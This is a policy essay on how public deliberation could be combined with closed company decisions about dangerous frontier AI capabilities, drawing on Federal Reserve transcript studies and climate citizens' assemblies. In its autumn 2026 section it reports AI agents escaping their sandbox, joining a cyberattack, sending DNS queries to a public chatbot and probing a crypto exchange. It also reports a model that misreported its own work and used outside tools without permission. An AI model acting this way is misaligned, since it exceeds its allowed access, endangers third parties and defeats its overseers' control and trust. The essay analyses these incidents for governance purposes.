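# Combining public deliberation with closed decision-making in frontier AI governance

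## Who decides about dangerous AI capabilities today

Frontier AI governance is the mix of company policies, laws and political agreements that steer the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. "Frontier AI" refers to both those models and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of this governance concerns dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. When a company finds signs of such a capability, somebody has to decide whether to keep training the model, let staff use it, sell it or stop developing it.

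Today closed groups inside AI companies make nearly all the decisions about dangerous capabilities, and the public mostly reads about them afterwards. These groups deliberate in confidence, on evidence the public cannot see. In public deliberation, members of the public hear evidence, weigh it together in an organised discussion and give a reasoned view.

### The companies' own thresholds

Most frontier companies tie these decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance by the developer, at which it must add safeguards or stop. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. Nine gave conditions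 for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for instance, gave conditions only for halting a release.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices real help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without a human. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws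 in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leadership. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result itself. It can also change the threshold, since all twelve policies in METR's review include a procedure for updating them. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders cannot be sure who assesses the risks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

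### One model, several decisions

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run or let one continue. The company alone decides, and outsiders see almost nothing during the run. Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Developers run this process in a sandbox, a digital environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside world. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

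The next stage is internal use, when only the company's staff can use the model. The April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimated that the public usually hears of a capability roughly three to nine months after it first exists, though this is an informed observer's guess. The newest and strongest systems are already in use at this stage, but legal duties are limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to models it has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

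A company may then choose a restricted release. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering some models to selected partners first. The company picks the partners, who can see what the model does, while everyone else has to rely on the announcement.

At OpenAI, at least, the recommendation on a public release goes up through the Safety Advisory Group. The company has since added earlier checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to release. Outsiders can examine the most at public release, because anyone can try the model and some laws oblige developers to publish their safety frameworks. Independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or review a developer's safety claims, may come in earlier, though NPR's *OpenAI announces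 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes much narrower access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The remaining decision, to pause, can come at any of these points. The autumn of 2026 provides better evidence about this decision than about the others.

### Autumn 2026

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped their sandbox. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks late that month and announced the pause on 18 August. It also introduced a rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that monitoring software must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes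 that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

A similar but smaller incident followed a month later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent working on an information-search task found it could use a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI published a technical report and said that work on its most capable models had stopped.

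The dates of OpenAI's training pause show how little of a pause is visible from outside. In its November account, OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, although an OpenAI manager's statement that the models "remained" stopped fits the earlier date better. On 23 October, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried the company's announcement of the restart. If OpenAI's dates are right, the public learned of the pause about five days after it began and seems to have learned of the restart about three weeks late.

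OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It set that condition itself and judged when it had met it. Outsiders could learn things independently only from traces the agents left on the open internet. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn could not get a comment from OpenAI.

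The closed process has also led to a cautious decision. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

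This counts in favour of internal review, because the company's own researchers raised the problem and the company gave up a launch over it. But neither fault falls within the three areas for which OpenAI's framework sets thresholds (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement).

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a model that fell short of its safety bar, and a reader of the published framework could not have known beforehand where that bar was.

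The day after the Journal's story, the heads of the frontier companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement, "morally binding" in its own terms, under which the companies regulate themselves. The accord gives federal approval to regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. The approval matters because the companies had named antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, as the main obstacle to coordinating on safety.

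The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to the new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Austin argues in an opinion piece that the government can now approve cooperation it likes and threaten cooperation it dislikes, above all any joint slowdown. Trump gave this view some support that September when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

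OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an industry body to coordinate testing and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that the stockbrokers' body works because a federal regulator oversees it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The public has had no formal part in these decisions, but pollsters have asked people about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast.

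| Pollster and dates | Sample | What the pollster asked | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% / 41% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% | 64% / 54% |
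| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% | 76% / 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 82% / 59% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", carry on or speed up | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | not published |

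The widest gap, 22 points, is between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, which were taken about a week apart. CBS only asked respondents to choose between speeds, while Quinnipiac also gave them a reason to slow down and an end point, which probably made slowing down easier to choose. News may also have affected the results, since OpenAI disclosed the second escape while Quinnipiac was conducting its poll. The 59% in January and the 71% in October don't show a trend, because Fox asked about the use of AI and The Economist asked about its advance.

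A majority favored slowing down under every wording, and in three of the four polls with a party breakdown, most Republicans agreed. But respondents answered on the spot, without hearing evidence, and none of the five questions was about who should decide on a particular model.

### Two claims that conflict

Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, and answers that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. This answer rests on the old principle that those who bear a risk should have a say in it. Few people in the industry reject that principle outright. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to establish democratic governance of frontier AI.

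However, some evidence about the risk is itself dangerous. In the case of Astra, for example, the most convincing proof that a model can break into well-protected systems is a set of working attacks on flaws that nobody has yet repaired, and publishing those attacks would give them to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. The risk of harm from spreading true information is called an information hazard, and biologists who study dangerous pathogens have dealt with it for decades.

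*Training AGI in Secret* argues for accepting more of that hazard. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) The essay predicts that only a few executives and officials will read the safety reports and decide which worries to dismiss. To prevent this, it proposes publishing what the newest systems can do, along with the argument that they are safe, and giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. The model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would stay secret.

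The essay's main reason for thinking the harm from openness is bearable is that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, kept its work secret from Congress but not from Stalin. That is a fair point about rival states. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the worry is also about small groups that have no spies and might learn something new from a published test result.

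One commenter on the essay argued that even with full disclosure, the public could not yet weigh in if invited, because no existing mechanism can faithfully combine the preferences of a whole population. The closest tests of this claim are earlier efforts to involve outsiders in decisions about technology. Governments have put contested technologies before citizens' assemblies, which are demographically balanced groups drawn by lot that study a question and make recommendations. Some people now propose one for AI. Constructive technology assessment brings developers and affected groups together while the developers can still change the technology. Transition management, a Dutch policy method, steers long-term change through shared visions and experiments. Its organisers begin by selecting a small, informal group of innovators.

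## Sorting what must be private from what can be public

Anyone combining a public process with a closed one must first decide what to keep private. Four reasons for secrecy come up in decisions about dangerous capabilities: information hazard, the security of the model and the company's systems, commercial secrecy, and candour among the people deciding. These reasons cover different material. A company may have good grounds for hiding a piece of attack code but none for hiding the rule it used to judge that code, so it makes more sense to decide whether each document or question needs secrecy than to close a whole meeting.

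### Four reasons and their tests

Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper "Information Hazards" lists many kinds of hazard, and three matter here. A data hazard is specific information that is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people towards something dangerous that they could have found anyway. For a model that can break into computer systems, working attack code is a data hazard, the news that a whole class of software shares a flaw is an idea hazard, and a headline about how easily the model got into water utilities is an attention hazard.

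An item should be private if reading it would let a capable attacker do something sooner, or more cheaply, than they could with what they can already find. Whoever wants to keep it private should be able to name the kind of attacker and the step it would help with. Attack code for an unrepaired flaw easily meets this test. Claims of attention hazard deserve the most suspicion, because almost any bad news about a product draws attention to it. Often the level of detail determines whether an item can be public. For example, nobody could mount an attack with OpenAI's public description of what Astra can do. Cyber hazards also tend to end once the software's maker has repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair, while a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous for far longer.

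The people who apply this test have a stake in the answer. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that company leaders and government officials will tend to exaggerate the downsides of openness, and that publishing the case for a system's safety doesn't help a rival build one faster. This bias is a reason to have someone outside the company apply the test, or at least check a sample of the results.

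Security justifies withholding information that would help someone steal a model's weights, break into the company's systems or get past its safeguards, such as the layout of the network or the blind spots of the monitoring software. It usually doesn't justify withholding the rules that the software enforces. Outsiders can judge whether OpenAI's 30-minute limit for alerting staff is quick enough without knowing which patterns trigger an alert. Since OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July, the possible intruders include the models themselves, which may be able to read whatever the company publishes.

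Commercial secrecy is the easiest reason to claim and the weakest. Whether it justifies withholding an item depends on whether a competitor would gain from the item and whether the item bears on a risk that other people carry. Prices and customers' names would often help a competitor and have little to do with the risk, so the company can keep them private. If an item helps competitors and also bears on the risk, the company can reasonably withhold it from the public, but not from the closed group or from an independent evaluator who has promised confidentiality. A company that cites the cost of delay as a reason to go ahead should have to state roughly how large that cost is, so that others can weigh it.

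Some motives for secrecy fail every test. *Training AGI in Secret* predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would hide it because they feared a public backlash, and because competitors might race harder or someone might slow the project or shut it down. It notes that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. Leaders who fear a public backlash or a legislature's refusal are afraid of the people whose consent is in question. The worry about competitors is more defensible because it resembles concern about an information hazard. *Training AGI in Secret* describes a change of mind on this point, from sharing that worry to thinking that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway. That is a guess, and a closed group would have to examine it each time.

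Privacy for the sake of candour protects the speakers rather than the information. Members of a group may keep quiet about doubts or half-formed ideas if outsiders will later read who said what. Candour justifies privacy if members would say something more useful in private.

| Reason | Test | What may stay closed | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Could a capable attacker do something sooner or more cheaply with it? | Attack code, recipes, the prompts that bring out the ability | When users have repaired the flaw; for pathogens, perhaps never |
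| Security | Would it make a theft or break-in easier? | Network layout, storage of the weights, blind spots in monitoring | When the company replaces the system or retires the model |
| Commercial secrecy | Would a competitor gain, and does it leave other people's risk untouched? | Prices, customers, many training methods | Often at release |
| Candour | Would members say something more useful in private? | Who said what while the group was still thinking | When the record can no longer hurt the speakers |

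### What an audience does to a discussion

Of the four, only candour rests on a claim about how people behave in meetings, and political theorists have long argued about that claim. Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the American constitution in secret in Philadelphia in 1787 with the French assembly that began work on a constitution in 1789 and debated in public. He saw advantages in both approaches. Speakers with an audience can't easily argue for a measure on the ground that it would make them rich. They have to give a reason that appeals to the general interest, and are then under some pressure to act on it. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. But an audience also makes it embarrassing to back down. James Madison, a delegate in Philadelphia, believed that members would have been slower to give their true opinions in public, and thought secrecy critical to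 the convention's success.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), Simone Chambers distinguishes two requirements of good discussion, that people test one another's reasons and that those reasons be ones outsiders could accept. Meeting in private helps with the testing because nobody is performing for an audience, but no outsiders are there to object. In a release meeting at an AI company, everyone may accept a rival's imminent launch as a good argument for releasing, without having to explain it to the people who would bear the risk.

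David Stasavage has modelled a different problem, posturing. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) describes his argument that representatives want the people they represent to think them loyal, so in an open meeting they may propose whatever those people like best. Delegates from campaign groups and ministries would feel this pressure on an AI panel.

Experts mostly want to look competent, so economists expect a record that outsiders will read to affect them in two ways. It gives members a reason to prepare, but also a reason to agree with everybody else, since that is the surest way to avoid being the only one who is wrong.

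### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on both effects comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the US Federal Reserve that sets interest rates. Its nineteen members are seven governors and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, and twelve vote. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts had been kept in an archive. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that the committee could not work properly if members' "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public. The Fed nevertheless agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and then did the same for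 new ones.

Researchers therefore have a nearly complete record of a committee's discussions, both when its members thought their words were private and after they knew that people would read them. The meetings stayed closed throughout, so the comparison tests the effect of publishing transcripts after a delay. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of letting the public watch.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use it. They studied the meetings from 1989 to 1997, at each of which Greenspan proposed an interest rate and then asked the others for their views. They used a record, drawn from the transcripts, of whether each member had agreed aloud. After 1993 members were less likely to disagree with him, even after controlling for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage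 ran the same analysis on the formal votes, which the Fed had always published, and found no effect, as expected.

Swank and colleagues give the raw counts from the same data. Voting members voiced 48 dissents in 325 statements of opinion (15%) in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, compared with 27 in 320 (8%) in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes fell even more steeply, from 35 to 13, although the Fed published votes in both periods. If Meade and Stasavage are right that the transcripts had no effect on votes, something else made the committee more agreeable in those years, and it may also explain part of the drop in voiced dissent.

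The second major study got round this problem by comparing members with one another. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, counted words, questions and figures in the transcripts and used software to sort the vocabulary into 40 themes, so they could measure what each member talked about. They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 for four years on either side of that date. They compared newcomers with more experienced members in the same meetings, because newcomers still have to earn a reputation and should care more about what readers will think. This comparison cancels out anything that affected the whole committee at once, such as a recession. It also cancels out the Fed's light editing of the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections and so distorted a simple count.

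| Part of the meeting | What the researchers counted | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer, against a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic outlook | Figures cited | +53% | +48% |
| Economic outlook | Questions asked | no clear change | no clear change |
| Choice of interest rate | Figures cited | +45% | +78% |
| Choice of interest rate | Words spoken | +30% | no clear change |
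| Choice of interest rate | Separate contributions | −16% | −34% |
| Choice of interest rate | Questions asked | −29% | −52% |

(Each percentage is a share of the average before November 1993.)

The gain and the loss appeared in different parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, which members spend weeks preparing for, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics. In the discussion of the interest rate, where members have to respond to the chairman's proposal on the spot, newcomers limited themselves to a few long statements, kept to a narrower range of topics and became about 3.5% more likely to go along with Greenspan. The same analysis with a pretended change in October 1990 showed almost no effect, which suggests that newcomers hadn't already been drifting this way.

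The evidence that members asked fewer questions is stronger than the evidence that they dissented less. Hansen and colleagues' dissent result did not hold when they sorted the words into 70 themes instead of 40, or when they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent. So publication seems to have made this committee stiffer and less curious, but its effect on open disagreement is less certain.

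Hansen and colleagues tested whether the better preparation made up for the loss by measuring how much the topics a member raised turned up in other members' later remarks. After 1993, newcomers' influence from one meeting to the next, including over Greenspan, rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. Influence over the chair matters most because the committee's final decision has historically followed the chair's preference far more closely than any other member's, according to University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in information probably outweighed the loss, but say this doesn't prove that interest-rate policy improved.

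Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to settle that. They collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and built a model in which members want to look both competent and unbiased. They counted a recommendation as correct if it suited the economy, meaning tight money in a boom and easy money in a recession. Openness reduced disagreement in their data too, but in their simulations it raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, because it improved decisions in recessions more than it worsened them in booms. This was mainly because members held back their personal leanings to look impartial. The result depends on how well the model describes the members' motives, but it counts against the assumption that less dissent means worse decisions.

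Publication can also move the real debate out of the formal meeting. Greenspan predicted that members would settle matters one to one beforehand and use the meeting to announce positions they had already agreed. Swank and colleagues think this is partly what happened. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors came to have their real argument at a board meeting on the Monday before, and that the next day's session consisted of prepared presentations. The regional presidents did not take part in the Monday meeting. Voiced dissents in the formal meetings fell from 17 to 5 among the governors and from 31 to 22 among the presidents. Hansen and colleagues' results got stronger when they left the governors out, so private talks can't explain everything. Still, if an AI safety committee includes outsiders and the staff fear the transcript, there is a clear risk that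 the staff will have their real discussion before the outsiders arrive.

Secrecy also distorts decisions. Swank and colleagues model three experts who start out sceptical of a change. Outsiders see only the decision, so they take approval to mean that all three experts found the evidence favourable, and such agreement makes the experts look able. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve the change when only two of them are convinced, and then claim that they agreed from the start. Closed committees do disagree more than they reveal. Iaryczower and colleagues found that 22% of spoken recommendations at the Fed differed from the final decision, while only 7% of votes did. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s that found a wider gap, with 9% dissent in published decisions and 40% in the judges' private conferences.

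The Bank of England kept some of both benefits. Its rate-setting committee met for two days, debating freely on the first and reading out prepared statements on the second. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor who reviewed the Bank's practices in 2014, recommended publishing only the second day's transcripts, after five to ten years. In *Transparency and accountability at the BoE*, Warsh wanted to preserve "a safe space for genuine deliberation". In remarks the Bank published, he praised the first day's discussion because members played devil's advocate and interrupted each other. In 2015 the Bank committed to releasing the second-day transcripts after eight years. Hansen and colleagues approve because members have done their thinking by the second day, so they have little left to conform about, but knowing that people will read the transcripts still makes them prepare.

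For frontier AI, then, the candour argument justifies keeping private who said what while a group is still deliberating. It doesn't justify withholding the evidence the group used, its criteria, or members' reasons for their final positions, and members give better reasons when they expect them to be read. The argument is also weaker inside a company than at a central bank. The Fed chairman can't fire a governor for disagreeing, but a safety researcher at an AI company may mainly fear retaliation from an executive in the room, and keeping the public out doesn't reduce that risk. The researcher needs a way to record a dissent that the executive can't trace or can't punish.

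### Four tasks, and who can do them

The four tests sort information, but a designer also has to sort the questions themselves, because only some of them call for knowledge that members of the public don't have. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 August 2026, usefully separates four jobs that people tend to lump together as AI governance.

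Xiyue thinks citizens' assemblies are exceptionally well suited to stating values, including how much risk a society will bear and for what, partly because nobody needs a quick answer. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires specialists and speed, and sharing the details with an assembly could create information hazards. Officials have to choose an emergency response quickly but shouldn't act without limits, so Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits beforehand and officials choose within them. Xiyue would bring the public back in afterward to review whether institutions acted legitimately.

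The post offers little evidence, but the division it proposes is sound with one correction. Xiyue's three reasons for keeping an assembly away from diagnosis are time, expertise and information hazards, but only the last is a reason for secrecy. Lack of time and expertise are reasons to give the job to specialists, who can work in public. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, a public body of engineers could have examined much of what happened, with closed sessions only for the parts that passed one of the tests above.

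Reviewing legitimacy is harder to keep public than Xiyue allows. An assembly that has set limits can't tell whether officials respected them if the relevant facts are secret. The standard of review and the verdict can be public, but somebody with access has to establish the facts.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Companies' capability thresholds don't fit neatly under any of Xiyue's four jobs, because each threshold combines a measurement with a judgement. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices real help beyond the tools of 2021. Evaluators can measure part of this by giving some novices the model and others only the older tools, then comparing how far each group gets. But somebody had to decide that help to novices was what mattered, that 2021 was the right baseline, and how much help counts as real. Experiments can't settle those choices,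 because they can't show how much extra danger other people ought to put up with.

A little arithmetic separates the two parts. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model really can do the dangerous thing. Let *M* be the harm from going ahead if it can, and *D* the cost of holding it back if it can't. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and holding back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Holding back is the better choice when

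*p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*).

If people regard a missed danger as nine times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should hold back whenever *p* is above 10%. If they regard it as only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%. Evaluators estimate *p*, and they may need secret evidence to do it. The ratio of *M* to *D* depends partly on facts, such as how many hospitals an attack could disable, but mostly on how people weigh those losses against the benefits they would lose through a delay. They can weigh these in general terms, before any particular model exists and without seeing attack code.

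The formula is too simple for real use. It treats the model as either dangerous or harmless and leaves out the option of releasing it with safeguards. Few people could say offhand whether a disaster is nine or ninety times as bad as a delay, so a public body would more likely work through examples and let others infer the ratio. But the formula does show where the line sits for a given ratio, and that evaluators cannot discover the line themselves.

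### One case, question by question

In an invented case, a developer tests a new model on forty replicas of well-protected computer networks. The model breaks into eleven without help; its predecessor broke into two. One attack uses a previously unknown flaw in software that controls pumps at water utilities, and the software's maker needs ninety days to repair it. The developer wants to give the model to twelve security firms in three weeks so they can look for flaws before criminals do. A closed group of company staff and outside specialists reviews the tests and estimates a 25% probability that the model could shut down a real utility unaided.

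| Question | Public, closed or mixed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much added risk to essential services is acceptable in exchange for better defences? | Public | A question of values that needs no secrets |
| How sure must the group be before the developer has to hold back? | Public | It sets the line for *p*, and people can set it beforehand |
| How does the attack on the pump software work? | Closed until users have installed the repair | Information hazard |
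| How many of the forty networks did the model enter? | Mixed | The count is safe to publish; the routes are not |
| Would the model do better with better tools? | Mixed | Specialists need the details; the public can have their estimate and their confidence in it |
| Could someone steal the model from the developer or a partner? | Mixed | The weak points are closed; the security standard, and whether each firm meets it, can be public |
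| Which firms get early access? | Mixed | The criteria are public; names may stay closed if they would guide thieves |
| What would a three-month delay cost the developer? | Mixed | Contracts are a commercial secret; the rough size is not, if the developer relies on it |
| What should happen if someone uses the attack tomorrow? | Mixed | The public sets the limits in advance; officials choose within them |
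| Who on the committee argued for release at first? | Closed | Candour |
| Did the group keep to its limits? | Mixed | Someone with access checks the facts; the standard and the verdict are public |

Most questions in the table are mixed, which is typical, because what sounds like one question usually has a general part and a specific part. Whoever marks a question "mixed" therefore has to write down which part is public and which is private. Otherwise the whole question will end up being handled in private, since that is the safer choice for the person deciding.

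With the group's figure at 25%, the developer holds the model back if the public has settled on a 10% line, but the security firms get it in three weeks if the public has settled on 33%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the line. A closed group that also chose the line would be making the public's decision, probably without noticing, because the choice would feel like a technical conclusion to its members. The group therefore has to receive the line in its mandate, the written terms that say what it may decide, by which criteria, and what it must report.

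### Can facts and values be separated at all?

Many philosophers would object that this scheme depends on a division that doesn't exist. Richard Rudner made the classic case in 1953, arguing that scientists who accept a hypothesis have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Scientists therefore make value judgments within the science itself, before anyone writes a policy.

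The invented case involves several such choices. Suppose that in three further tests the model got in only after a tester restarted it. Counting those tests would raise the number of break-ins from eleven to fourteen. One specialist thinks replicas are easier to attack than real utilities and lowers the estimate to 8%, while another thinks criminals will build better tools than the testers had and raises it to 30%. Because the public's threshold is 10%, choosing between these estimates as part of the measurement determines whether the model exceeds it.

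Rudner's point is correct, and it rules out having evaluators report a single verdict that everybody treats as fact. The work can still be divided. The closed group can report a range, list the choices that produced it, and check whether reversing each choice would change the outcome. Restarting the model may not matter, but the dispute over replicas does, so the group shouldn't settle it by its own preferences. The mandate can set a rule for such cases, such as using the high end of the range whenever the range crosses the threshold. The public can debate that rule in advance without knowing anything about pumps.

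A harder problem is that a scheme like this covers only what somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, did not cover the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Deciding what to test for is a judgement about what matters, and evaluators tend to make it early, when outsiders are least likely to be watching. The list of tested dangers should therefore be public, at least in general terms.

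People's values may also shift when they learn the facts. Someone who accepted a 10% line while thinking of stolen credit cards might want a stricter one for drinking water. The closed group will be the first to know that water is at stake, and if it says nothing, it may be applying a preference the public would no longer hold if it knew. The group could ask the public whether its answer would change if the system at risk were a public utility. That would tell an attacker very little, since utilities are obvious targets.

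## Holding a citizens' assembly: the record on earlier technologies

If the public is to set the limits that a closed group applies, it needs a way to reach a considered view. In a citizens' assembly, members spend several weekends hearing evidence and debating it before making recommendations. Researchers call assemblies and similar, smaller bodies mini-publics. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) cites studies of nearly 200 mini-publics and concludes that most have had little effect, because politicians chose only the recommendations they liked.

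Some of that is the politicians' fault and some comes from the design. Comparing two climate assemblies makes the effect of design easier to see, because they overlapped in time and had almost the same subject. Six committees of the British parliament commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met from January to May 2020. President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, largely using the researchers' own notes, since four of the five sat in on one or both.

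### What each choice changes

The wording of the question limits what members can recommend. The British committees asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target already in law. In France the government negotiated the wording with Gilets Citoyens, the activists who had called for the convention, and the question became how to cut emissions by "at least 40%" by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice". The French members had more room, and proposed strict rules on advertising and a law against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. British members could add their own proposals only in the last session. Two would have brought the 2050 date forward, but neither won a majority. Demski and colleagues warn against concluding that informed people were happy with 2050, because the organisers had given them no evidence for an earlier date. An AI assembly would have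 the same problem if a government asked it which safeguards a company needs before releasing a dangerous model, because members would not be asked whether the company should be allowed to release it.

To select members, the French organisers started with 300,000 randomly generated phone numbers and reached 11,400 people, whom they asked about their circumstances and whether they would take part. From these they chose 190 to fill quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. They summoned 178, of whom 104 attended every session, 56 attended some, and 18 never came or dropped out. They paid members €84 a day and covered child care and lost income. The quotas worked fairly well. At the first session, women made up 49% of members, compared with 48% of the population. Managers and professionals were overrepresented, with 14% of the seats against 9% of the population, and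 skilled industrial workers were underrepresented, with 8% against 13%.

The French organisers did not set a quota for opinion. Giraudet and colleagues surveyed the members and a sample of the public, and found that the two groups had fairly similar general politics, but the members worried more about the environment and trusted other people more. People who already care about the climate are more likely to give up seven weekends for it. The British organisers also balanced their group by attitude to climate change. An AI assembly would need to do something similar, because people with strong feelings about AI are probably the most likely to accept the invitation.

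*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes a policy brief by the EU-funded project EU-CIEMBLY. The brief argues that people who face several disadvantages at once, such as poverty and disability, can be present in an assembly and still go unheard. It recommends childcare, transport, digital training, and facilitators who notice which styles of speaking are taken more seriously. The project's first pilot, in Colchester, England, finished early this year and let the communities most affected help set the agenda. Two more pilots will follow, so it is too early to say whether these measures change what an assembly recommends.

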